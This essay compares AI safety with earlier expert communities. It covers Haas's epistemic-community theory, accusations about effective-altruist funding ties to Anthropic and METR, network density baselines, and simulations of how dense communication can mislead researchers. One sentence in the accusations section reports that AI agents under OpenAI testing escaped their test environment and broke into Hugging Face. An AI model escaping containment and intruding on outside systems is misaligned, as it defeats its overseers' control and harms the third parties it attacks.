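# Expert communities in arms control, climate and nuclear safety as comparisons for AI safety

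## What is an epistemic community?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2025 and 2026, critics accused it of being one interlocking network of laboratories, funders and nonprofits, and defenders commonly answered that any small specialist field is close-knit. The expert communities in Cold War arms control, climate assessment and nuclear engineering can help test that answer, because enough time has passed to see where close ties among experts helped policy and where they hid errors.

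Political scientists call an influential group of experts an epistemic community, from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The standard definition comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*: "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", who also have "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" in that domain. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) traces the term to the sociologist Burkart Holzner in 1968 and credits Haas's father, Ernst, with bringing the idea into international relations, though according to Powerbase's wiki entry *Epistemic community*, Ernst gave the credit to his son. The meaning settled with the 1992 issue of *International Organization* that Peter Haas's article introduced. Its case studies cover trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling,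 the ozone layer, food aid, central banking and the economic settlement after the Second World War.

### Four things that members share

Haas required the members of an epistemic community to have four things in common besides expertise. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Olga Löblová, 2018) applies all four to one group: the health economists, statisticians, public health specialists and clinicians who promoted health technology assessment from the mid-1970s. Health technology assessment is the systematic evaluation of what a treatment achieves and costs, and the expensive new CT scanner was the first major occasion for it.

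1. Values, which give members a reason to act at all. The assessors held that public budgets should pay only for treatments that are effective, or cost-effective.
2. Causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces a problem and what a given policy would do about it. They believed that decisions based on evidence distribute health care resources better.
3. Notions of validity, or common standards for weighing evidence. They agreed that one can assess the value of a treatment and put its benefits and costs into numbers or categories.
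4. A policy aim, which members pursue in the belief that it will improve human welfare. They wanted governments to adopt health technology assessment as an answer to rising health budgets.

Members need not be natural scientists, work in several countries or hold regular formal meetings. Haas expected epistemic communities to be fairly small. The definition does not depend on how many members have worked for, funded or trained one another, so a field can qualify even if its members are scattered, and close connections alone do not make it an epistemic community.

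Haas suggested finding the members by looking for names that recur on delegation lists and among the drafters of background reports, then reading their early publications, testimony and speeches. Where a field works with equations, researchers can check whether the key variables in two experts' models agree. Network analysis can then show how the beliefs spread. This is slow work, and few scholars have done it. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities* (2011), Claire Dunlop counted 638 articles, chapters and books from 54 disciplines that cite Haas's article, and found that authors rarely use the four shared beliefs to identify a community. More often they apply the term loosely to any group of experts who advise on policy.

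### How experts gain influence

Haas disagreed with colleagues who explained what states do mainly by power and wealth. He argued that a government often does not know what its interest is on a technical question, and he described what happens next in three steps: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

Haas considers a government uncertain when its success depends heavily on what other states choose, or when its actions have many consequences that it can only partly estimate. His examples are strategies for averting nuclear destruction and the suspected threat to the ozone layer. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, and often only a crisis makes them seek help. A crisis also weakens the usual influences on policy, because leaders cannot easily tell who their allies will be or which course will keep them in power, and established procedures may stop working.

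At that point, officials want to know how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they intervened in it. Raw data is not enough, so experts supply an interpretation, which reflects their wider outlook. In the last step, members of the community take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats. Their view then becomes part of these institutions' routine, and the cooperation it supports can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

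Experts can affect decisions by explaining causes and forecasting the results of each option, including who would win and who would lose. They can trace links between issues, so that a remedy in one area does not cause trouble in another. They can help a government work out its interests, and sometimes persuade it to revise them. In drafting policy, much of their power comes from ruling out options, because politicians choose from those that remain. Haas acknowledged that some politicians call in experts to justify what they already want to do, and to have someone to blame if it fails. Even then, he argued, the experts may steer policy towards goals that the politicians never had in mind.

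In a later encyclopedia article, *Policy Knowledge*, Haas (2001) named a reputation for impartial expertise as the main source of these communities' power. Accusing a field of being a self-serving network therefore damages it even if its advice is sound.

None of this guarantees success. Löblová describes how Poland's health assessors ran workshops for officials, key members gained influence in the health ministry, and the community persuaded the minister. A Czech community actively pursued the same aim but failed.

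### Neighbouring groups

Plenty of other groups also try to shape policy, and Haas drew a diagram to tell them apart. It consists of two grids. One sorts groups by whether they share principled beliefs (values) and causal beliefs; the other by whether they share interests and whether they have an agreed body of knowledge. Put together, the grids give this:

| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
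|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Disciplines and professions | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Coalitions of government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and single agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

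M. J. Peterson's study of whaling in the 1992 issue distinguishes an epistemic community from other kinds of group. The cetologists, who studied whales, formed an epistemic community, while the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition formed around the issue. A profession also differs from an epistemic community. Economists as a whole share methods but not political commitments, but a subgroup such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community because its members agree on what causes slumps and what governments should do about them. According to Haas, government agencies work largely to protect their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may take agency posts, but they use the leverage to pursue an aim they already had.

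The boundaries are less firm than they look in the table. Haas distinguished the British and American economists who helped design the postwar settlement from the full epistemic communities elsewhere in the issue, but Cross and Dunlop both call these economists an epistemic community.

### The withdrawal test

Haas's sharpest contrast between experts and lobbyists concerns how they respond to contrary evidence. He wrote that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, and that an interest group would not. Dunlop cites a 1990 formulation by Haas in which the experts would retract their advice or suspend judgement. The idea is attractive because it distinguishes the two groups by their conduct, without regard to motives or connections. Experts are entitled to speak only because of their causal account, so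 they lose that standing if it fails, whereas an industry lobby whose favourite study is discredited finds another.

The test is hard to apply because it predicts behaviour in a situation that may never arise, so it cannot be used to judge a community whose beliefs have not yet run into serious trouble. Haas's own evidence is slightly different, because it shows experts defending their professional judgement against outsiders, whereas withdrawal would require them to give that judgement up. He pointed to atmospheric scientists who kept to their findings against the immediate economic needs of the company that employed them, and to the US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds.

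Members also have a respectable alternative to leaving, since Haas allowed that new information may set off intense internal debate, after which the community refines its ideas and reaches a new consensus. An outsider can find it hard to tell whether members have honestly improved a theory or altered it to save a favoured policy.

Haas observed that members' institutional links and informal networks give them moral support for beliefs that others may regard as marginal, and also discourage them from recanting. He counted this as a source of solidarity and persistence, but it is also a reason to doubt that members would withdraw when the evidence required it. Political alliances add to this doubt. James Sebenius, in the same 1992 issue, argued that experts win by bargaining and by building coalitions with other groups, and Dunlop notes that scholars have hardly studied what happens to a community's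 beliefs once such alliances settle. A historian can still look for dated, public changes of mind, which are close to withdrawal, especially those that lost the community something it wanted.

### Who sets the standard of proof

In Haas's definition, the members also decide whether an anomaly is serious, using notions of validity that are "internally defined". He thought outsiders would usually accept that the experts have validity tests of some kind, but might not be able to identify or evaluate them. Professional pedigrees and validity tests also act as a barrier to entry and limit other groups' influence on the debate.

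Epistemic communities raise a worry about insularity, the tendency to take information, criticism and recruits mainly from inside the group. If the people who hold a belief also set the test for it and choose who may apply the test, an error they all share can pass every check they have. Haas wrote that epistemic communities supply agreed knowledge but "do not necessarily generate truth", and his concern was their political influence, not the correctness of their advice.

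Ernst Haas's version closes part of this gap. His communities profess a belief in reality tests from outside the community, so their claims have to meet standards that the wider policy world shares. Peter Haas, his son, attributed the disagreement to a difference in historical outlook. Ernst wanted to show collective decisions becoming more rational over time, which requires experts and the people they advise to validate knowledge on a common basis. Peter was more sceptical of universal standards and settled for what he called the less ambitious internal tests.

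The son's caution has some merit. An outside test needs outsiders who are competent to run it, and a young or highly technical field may have very few. He also expected shared distortions to shrink over time, or at least to become detectable by informed study. But by his own account, social pressure ended the two pathological cases he mentioned, Nazi medical science and Trofim Lysenko's evolutionary doctrines in the Soviet Union. That pressure was an outside check, and it worked slowly.

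The weakness is easier to see when expert communities disagree. Dunlop's studies of growth hormones for livestock and of a biotech hormone for dairy cows found that European and American expert communities interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and that governments used them to justify different policies. Jeremy Youde found two communities in South Africa that understood AIDS in fundamentally different ways and gave very different advice. Internal standards alone cannot settle such a dispute, because each community may meet its own.

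### What later scholars changed

Cross complained in 2013 that the research had hardly advanced in twenty years and had, if anything, narrowed. Most studies looked at scientists, environmentalists or economists, though Haas had allowed for other professions. Cross argued that diplomats, judges, bankers and military officers can form epistemic communities too. Most studies also examined a single case, which can show that one group of experts affected one decision but does little to explain why another, equally expert group did not.

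The cases were also unusually successful. Dunlop calls Haas's work on the Mediterranean an extreme example that shows the most influence experts can have. Experts there led governments to cooperate against pollution in ways they otherwise would not have. She adds that governments create some of the communities that advise them. For instance, politicians had already settled on European monetary union when they asked the Delors Committee to work out how to achieve it. When officials choose both the experts and the goal, a policy that matches the advice is weak evidence that the experts influenced it.

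One remedy is to study failures, as Löblová does. Another is to study expert groups that never became communities. Cross (2015), in *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, examined the European Defence Agency, which had about 130 professional staff, and the EU's intelligence analysis centre. She checked whether each group achieved more than its formal task required, whether its members had worked together before or met informally, and whether they shared a professional culture independent of their employer. She found little evidence of any of these at either body. She blamed strict hierarchy combined with a limited mandate at the Agency, and a profession built on secrecy at the intelligence centre. Her list of other secretive professions includes computing and parts of the corporate world.

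That leaves the question of how much members have to agree. Dunlop objected in an earlier article that Haas's framework does not make clear which of the four shared beliefs matters most. Cross proposed replacing the yes-or-no definition with a scale of cohesion, based on how rigorously a community selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. She set no minimum for any of these. She hypothesized that more cohesive communities have more influence. As an example of what agreement can do, she noted that governments adopted the first international sanitary guidelines only after scientists agreed, in the late 1890s, that a microbe and not foul vapours caused cholera.

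But the cholera experts had settled the question. Cross also holds that strong social bonds can help a community get past differences of substance and so persuade outsiders more effectively, which is less reassuring than agreement reached by settling the question. She reports that when capitals instruct their senior EU military officials to go against an existing consensus, the officials often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out, so nobody senior is there to argue for the objection.

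## Is any small specialist field as close-knit as AI safety?

Haas defined an epistemic community by what its members know and believe, without specifying who pays, employs or assesses whom. Critics of AI safety have based their case mainly on these financial and professional ties. Most of the ties involve effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with a given amount of money or time, which funded much early AI safety work.

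### The accusations

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks meant that Anthropic was stirring up alarm for commercial advantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere.

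In November Sacks widened the accusation to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Eva Roytburg's *Fortune* article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign financed by effective altruist billionaires. As evidence, he relied on a network map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology companies. She had listed hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development, and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The largest "by far", she wrote, was Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

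Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the existential risks that concern the donors. If a campaign had reshaped public opinion, it would presumably have spread the donors' fears.

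Sacks had left his formal role by April 2026 (Smith, 2026, *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*), but the critics had new events to cite that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. On 26 August, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the break-in. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew well over 100 million views, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, presented all this as a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win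 support for a slowdown.

A memo that circulated in the White House in late September took up the theme. It called effective altruism catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. An AFP report, Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), adds that the memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a jibe at its concern for farmed animals. In these accounts, the memo attacks what effective altruists believe and contains little about who is tied to whom. Not all the critics support Trump. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, which is hostile to both sides, says the movement has become a coalition with money, media reach and lobbying power.

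### Documented ties and inferred plans

Some of the evidence in the Stanford Review's article deserves more trust than the rest because it concerns jobs, grants and donations that readers can check. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the open letter. Encode AI has support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that Tallinn founded. The Review lists the same fund among Redwood's largest donors, and METR's website names it as a source of grant recommendations. Redwood and METR both investigated the break-in. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, and METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters. These ties are relevant to anyone weighing the letter and the investigation as independent evidence.

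The Review also reports that Anthropic is the largest contributor to Representative Jay Obernolte's 2025–26 campaign committee and the second largest to Ted Lieu's. Both introduced AI bills on 23 July. The donations are documented, but they don't show what either congressman would have done without them.

The second kind of evidence is timing. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. Three accounts, including that of Encode AI's general counsel, reposted him within a quarter of an hour, although his account was less than a week old and had no followers. This is decent evidence that Coxon arranged the interview in advance and that some people knew the post was coming, but it is not evidence about July. People with similar views who react to the same break-in will act within weeks of one another whether or not anybody directs them.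 The Review produces no proof of a plan, such as a draft that passed between the organisations, an instruction from a donor, or a grant conditional on signing. It also treats accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum as ties, although an account shows no more than an interest in the subject.

Others infer a plan from the movement's doctrine. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* presents a map of the whole movement and argues that its adherents want to control both AI development and AI safety. It infers this from their ethics, in which even a small chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the hundreds of groups she examined form a top-down movement. Eva Roytburg observes that the groups share similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. Members of any epistemic community hold the same causal beliefs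 by definition, so they would be expected to share language too.

### Who pays for METR?

The most specific accusation concerns METR, an evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests AI systems or reviews their safety). Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, argued that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund his foundations, that the foundations support METR, and that METR then reviews Anthropic favorably. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the argument without checking it. The argument has four links, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

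The first is solid, since Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds Anthropic shares. *Forbes* put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation. The second, from the shares to the grants, is less clear. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not go to his organisation, which is legally separate from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures' latest tax filing sorts private investments into broad categories and does not name Anthropic.

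The third link requires the money to reach METR. The funders METR names include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. METR says it has many other supporters, so the link is possible but unproven. The fourth link is that the money has softened METR's verdicts, and Protos's only evidence for this is Bass's description of the reviews as positive. A fair test would compare METR's findings on Anthropic with its findings on other developers, allowing for real differences between their models.

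METR replies that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and takes no compensation for its risk assessments. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. These rules mean that Anthropic does not pay METR to assess it, but they do not cover a foundation that merely owns shares in a developer.

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models and depends on the companies for access. It also hires from the same pool of people as they do. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, its staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains that METR has to hire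 people who might otherwise work for the companies because the safety arguments it checks depend on details of how the companies train their models.

One family tie also bears on independence. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. If Weiss-Blatt's ranking of donors is right, Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder, and Anthropic is one of the companies the field is supposed to scrutinise. Karnofsky's job at Anthropic would matter even if METR had never received money from Coefficient Giving, because other safety groups have.

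Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. In response to the wider attack, he told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith. He said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health has received much more of the movement's money for years. This is a fair answer to the White House memo, but it does little to address the charge about networks, because a small share of a very large donor's budget can still be most of a small field's income.

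The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, likewise defends the movement's aims, and an *Economist* leader, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, complains that critics attack the people and neglect the argument. Both have a point about the quality of the attacks. But a good argument for taking AI risk seriously does not answer a question about an evaluator's income, which concerns people and institutions.

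### What size alone explains

Defenders of AI safety who say that any small specialist field is close-knit are making three claims: that small numbers alone make a field close-knit, that AI safety is no more close-knit than comparable fields, and that being close-knit is therefore harmless. The first claim needs only a calculation, the second needs measurements of several fields, and the third needs a record of what close-knit fields got right and wrong. Evidence for one claim does not support the others.

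A small field will be denser than a large one if people in both have the same number of working ties. Density is the share of all possible ties in a group that exist. Suppose that everyone in a field keeps 20 working ties, which is about as many as a busy person can manage. In a field of 100, each person could have 99, so density is 20/99, or about 20%. In a field of 10,000, it is 20/9,999, or about 0.2%. The small field is about a hundred times as dense, even though its members are no more sociable and have not colluded.

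The clustering coefficient, the chance that two people tied to a third are also tied to each other, can be even more misleading. Take twelve papers, each by a separate team of five. Everyone's co-authors have worked with one another, so the coefficient is 1, its maximum, even though no two teams are connected. The 60 authors have 120 ties out of a possible 1,770, a density of about 7%. With a hundred such teams, density would fall below 1% and the coefficient would still be 1. A co-authorship map of those teams would show tight cliques only because people write papers in groups.

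Size alone does not determine how close-knit a field is, because the number of ties per person varies enormously. The physicist Mark Newman supplied the standard baselines. *The Structure of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2001) links researchers who wrote papers together between 1995 and 1999, and his 2004 follow-up adds mathematicians, using papers from a longer period. A network's density is the average number of co-authors per person divided by the number of other people in the network.

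| Field | Authors | Average co-authors | Density | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 1,520,251 | 18.1 | 0.001% | 0.07 |
| Mathematics | 253,339 | 3.9 | 0.002% | 0.15 |
| High-energy physics, all | 56,627 | 173 | 0.3% | 0.73 |
| Physics preprints | 52,909 | 9.7 | 0.02% | 0.43 |
| Computer science | 11,994 | 3.6 | 0.03% | 0.50 |
| High-energy physics, theory only | 8,361 | 3.9 | 0.05% | 0.33 |

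The theorists in the last row are the smallest group, but high-energy physics as a whole has almost seven times as many people and is more than six times as dense. Papers from large experiments have hundreds of authors, while theorists work alone or in pairs. A defender of AI safety therefore cannot rely only on its small size, since a field's working habits can matter more than the number of people in it.

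*Random Graphs with Arbitrary Degree Distributions and Their Applications* (2001), by Newman, Steven Strogatz and Duncan Watts, also addresses the problem of the isolated teams. It calculates how much clustering would arise if people joined teams at random, given the real team sizes and the real number of teams per person. The calculation gave 0.19 for physics, where the measured figure was 0.45, and 0.04 for biomedicine, where it was 0.09. Joint papers alone therefore account for a little under half of the clustering, and the rest reflects something about how scientists choose their partners. For directors of large American companies, whose interlocking boards critics have long mapped, the predicted and measured figures were both 0.59. The dispute about AI safety needs the same comparison between the field's measured clustering and the amount its team sizes would produce anyway.

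### What the study of AI safety papers measured

The nearest thing to a measurement of how close-knit AI safety is comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Roytburg and Miller, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, examined how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias and surveillance. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed authors as safety or ethics if their papers matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed otherwise. To keep the collaboration network from being too sparse, they dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 people.

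They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one of the two communities. The figure is 73.5% for ties that involve a safety author and 68.2% for ties that involve an ethics author. The overall figure can be higher than both if the count leaves out mixed authors, because each tie between the communities then counts once in the total but lowers both separate figures. For every tie between the communities, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, and 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83%. If they counted this way, the 83.1% omits the 2,328 mixed authors, who are 51% of the network.

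Chance does not explain the division between safety and ethics authors. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had chosen collaborators without regard to camp, about half of their ties would have stayed inside one camp. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels and rewired the network at random, and neither test reproduced the division they had observed. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the network as a whole rather than from the division.

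These findings do not measure density or clustering, and the study includes no other field for comparison. High-energy theorists might show a similar gap from experimentalists. The gap is still some evidence of insularity, because it counts against the claim that AI safety mixes freely with its nearest neighbour. The study also gives reason to doubt that AI safety is a single tight circle. Only 23.6% of pairs of safety authors are connected by five steps or fewer, where a step is a shared paper, and only 40% by seven or fewer. The true figures may be higher, since papers published outside the twelve conferences could supply further links.

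A larger problem is that the study and the accusations cover somewhat different groups of people. The study's safety keywords include interpretability, adversarial testing and validation, and it counted 9,634 people as pure safety authors before removing those with only one paper. Sacks and the Stanford Review are talking about a much smaller set of donors, nonprofits and company staff, who often publish their work as reports on their own websites. The study covers only conference proceedings, so it would miss those reports.

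Deciding whom to count as a member of a field matters as much as deciding how to measure the ties between members. If someone maps AI safety by following one donor's grants, everyone on the map will have a tie to that donor because of how the map was made. A fair comparison would define each field's membership by a rule that does not depend on ties, then count the same kind of tie over the same number of years in each field. Until somebody does this, the claims that AI safety is unusually close-knit and that it is no more so than comparable fields are both guesses. Critics have skipped this kind of comparison before. The Wegman report of 2006 used a co-authorship map against climate scientists without comparing it with maps of other fields.

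Even if the second claim were true, the third would not follow, because a condition can be common without being safe. If every field of a few hundred people is close-knit, then every such field may run the same risk that its members share an error no one is well placed to notice.

### Ties of money, employment and evaluation

Co-authorship is a fairly harmless tie because it is mutual and appears on the paper, where reviewers can take it into account. A grant is one-sided, since the donor can end it and the recipient usually cannot replace it quickly. Outsiders may also never learn of it. An evaluation is one-sided too, and it is useful only if the evaluator could give a bad verdict without serious harm to itself.

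Density is a poor guide to dependence on a single donor. Suppose that 30 nonprofits live on grants from one donor and have no dealings with one another. That makes 30 ties out of a possible 465, a density of about 6%, which is almost the same as for the twelve separate teams. The clustering coefficient is zero because no two nonprofits are tied to each other. By these measures the nonprofits look less close-knit than the twelve teams, yet the donor could close them all. The useful figure is the share of each organisation's income that comes from its largest donor, which can be found in accounts and tax filings but not in a map of co-authors.

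A small field need not have few funders. In a field of 100 people, each person can have at most 99 colleagues, but any number of foundations and governments could fund the work. METR lists supporters ranging from a British government institute to an American charitable trust, which shows that an evaluator can find money outside effective altruism. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Protos doubles this to get $142 million a year, but the commitments may cover several years.

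Evaluators disagree about the remedy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay and model themselves on larger, established industries. METR refuses compensation for its assessments. An evaluator paid by a developer may not want to lose a customer, while one that refuses payment relies on donors, who in this field may own shares in the developer.

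The small-field reply is partly right about employment. Few people can judge how a company trained a frontier model, and most of those who can have worked at such a company. But companies and evaluators can still choose the terms on which evaluators work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems comparable to what its own risk assessors have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its conclusions without prior approval, subject to limited redactions such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone in the highest. In the lowest, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. If Anthropic removes something from a METR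 report, METR may tell readers and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

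## Why might a closely connected group settle on a wrong answer?

Close ties may make a field's members more likely to agree on something false, even without bias, secrecy or bad faith. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer simulation to show that honest researchers can be wrong more often when everyone sees everyone else's results. He used "epistemic community" to mean any group of researchers who exchange findings, a looser sense than Haas's. His simulation was among the earliest in network epistemology, which Zollman (2025) defines as the study of how a social network's structure influences the beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon.

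### The model

Zollman took the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who had compared it to African farmers deciding whether to switch to a new seed. In his version, medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that might be better or worse. The simulation has four steps:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
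2. Everyone tries the treatment they think is better on a batch of patients. The old treatment works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
3. Each researcher sees their own results and those of their neighbours (the people they have links to). They then revise their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
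4. They choose again, and the rounds continue until either all of them use the old treatment or all of them are more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Once everyone has gone back to the old treatment, they never switch again, because its results give them no information about the new one. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because people using a new treatment that is worse keep producing evidence against it until they stop. The model therefore describes only one kind of error, which is giving up too early on a better idea.

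Zollman compared three arrangements of researchers. In a ring, each researcher sees only the results of the two people beside them. A wheel is a ring in which one member is also linked to everybody else. In a complete network, everybody is linked to everybody else. With ten people, these arrangements have 22%, about 40% and 100% of the possible links. He ran each arrangement 10,000 times at each of several small group sizes. The ring reached the right answer most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring was the slowest.

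Bala and Goyal had already found that a "royal family", a few people whom everyone watches, could mislead an infinitely long line of learners who would otherwise find the truth. But groups can also go wrong without such people, since the complete network, in which everyone watches everyone, did worse than the wheel, which has one person at its centre. When Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six people, density predicted errors better than any other common measure. Groups with less clustering also did better, and inequality in the number of links made no difference.

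In a dense group, one person's unlucky results reach everybody at once. Zollman compared a complete network of six people, in which everyone sees everyone else's results, with the most reliable network of that size. After a disappointing round for the new treatment, about four times as many people switched treatments in the complete network. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

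### One unlucky run

A later version of the model, from 2010, represents a researcher's belief about the new method with two numbers, written Beta(a, b), which act like counts of past successes and failures. The estimated success rate is a divided by a + b. Each new success adds one to a, and each new failure adds one to b. Researchers use the new method if their estimate is above 0.5, the known success rate of the old one.

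Suppose the new method works 60% of the time. Researcher A starts at Beta(5,4), an estimate of 0.56, and researcher B starts at Beta(6,3), an estimate of 0.67. A tests first and gets 3 successes in 10 trials. A result this low or lower happens in about 1 in 18 such runs. A's belief becomes Beta(8,11), an estimate of 0.42, and A gives up on the method.

What happens next depends on whether B hears about it. If B does, B adds the same 3 successes and 7 failures, drops to Beta(9,10), or 0.47, and gives up too. Nobody is left to find out that the run was a fluke. If B doesn't hear, B goes on testing. Suppose that B's next 20 trials bring 12 successes, exactly the average, and that the two then tell each other everything:

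| Stage | A's estimate | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| After A's bad run, if B hears at once | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| After A's bad run, if B does not hear | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| After B's 20 further trials, with all results shared | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Both now prefer the new method, even though they have taken A's bad run fully into account. Neither researcher reasons badly at any point, but B heard about the run late and so had time to collect 20 more results, which made the difference.

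Zollman gave an example with four researchers, two of whom test a new treatment. Both get mildly discouraging results, which would happen 16% of the time even though the new treatment is better. After they share their results, even the most optimistic of the four becomes less confident that the new treatment is better, falling from 0.66 to 0.46, and stops testing it. If she had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another experiment.

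### How narrow is the effect?

Ten years later, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulation with a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They compared rings with complete networks in groups of 4 to 100 people, with batches of 1 to 6,000 trials and a new treatment that worked up to 70% of the time. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 trials, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

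The ring's advantage in accuracy also mostly disappeared in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original 0.1-point difference between treatments, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. For practical problems, the ring's small gain in accuracy is probably not worth the extra time.

The example of A and B shows why a closely connected group is unlikely to settle on a wrong answer when the problem is easy. If the new method worked 80% of the time, A would have less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing 3 or fewer successes in 10 trials. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse links improve accuracy only when inquiry is difficult, which in the model means few researchers, small batches of data and options that perform almost equally well. Otherwise, restricting communication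 only slows the group down.

Rosenstock and colleagues also objected to less communication as a remedy, since it withholds data from people who already have too little. In a 2016 preprint they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", though the wording in the published article is a little milder. Stubborn or curious researchers, who keep testing an option that looks worse, would prevent a group from abandoning it too early. So would a standard for how much data anyone needs before rejecting a theory. A rule that nobody may drop a method before 30 trials would have kept A and B from quitting early without withholding data from either of them.

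But one of Zollman's later findings, that a group needs a period in which its members disagree, held in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. Dense connections do harm by cutting that period short.

*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) compares a changing network based on real contacts with several standard networks, using 10,000 simulations of each. Groups agreed on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, all on the harder problems and in the complete network, where everyone is connected to everyone else. Groups in the realistic network never agreed on the wrong answer, but they agreed on the right one less often than groups in most of the other networks, so they must usually have failed by not agreeing at all. Officials who need advice may find a lack of agreement almost as unhelpful as a wrong answer.

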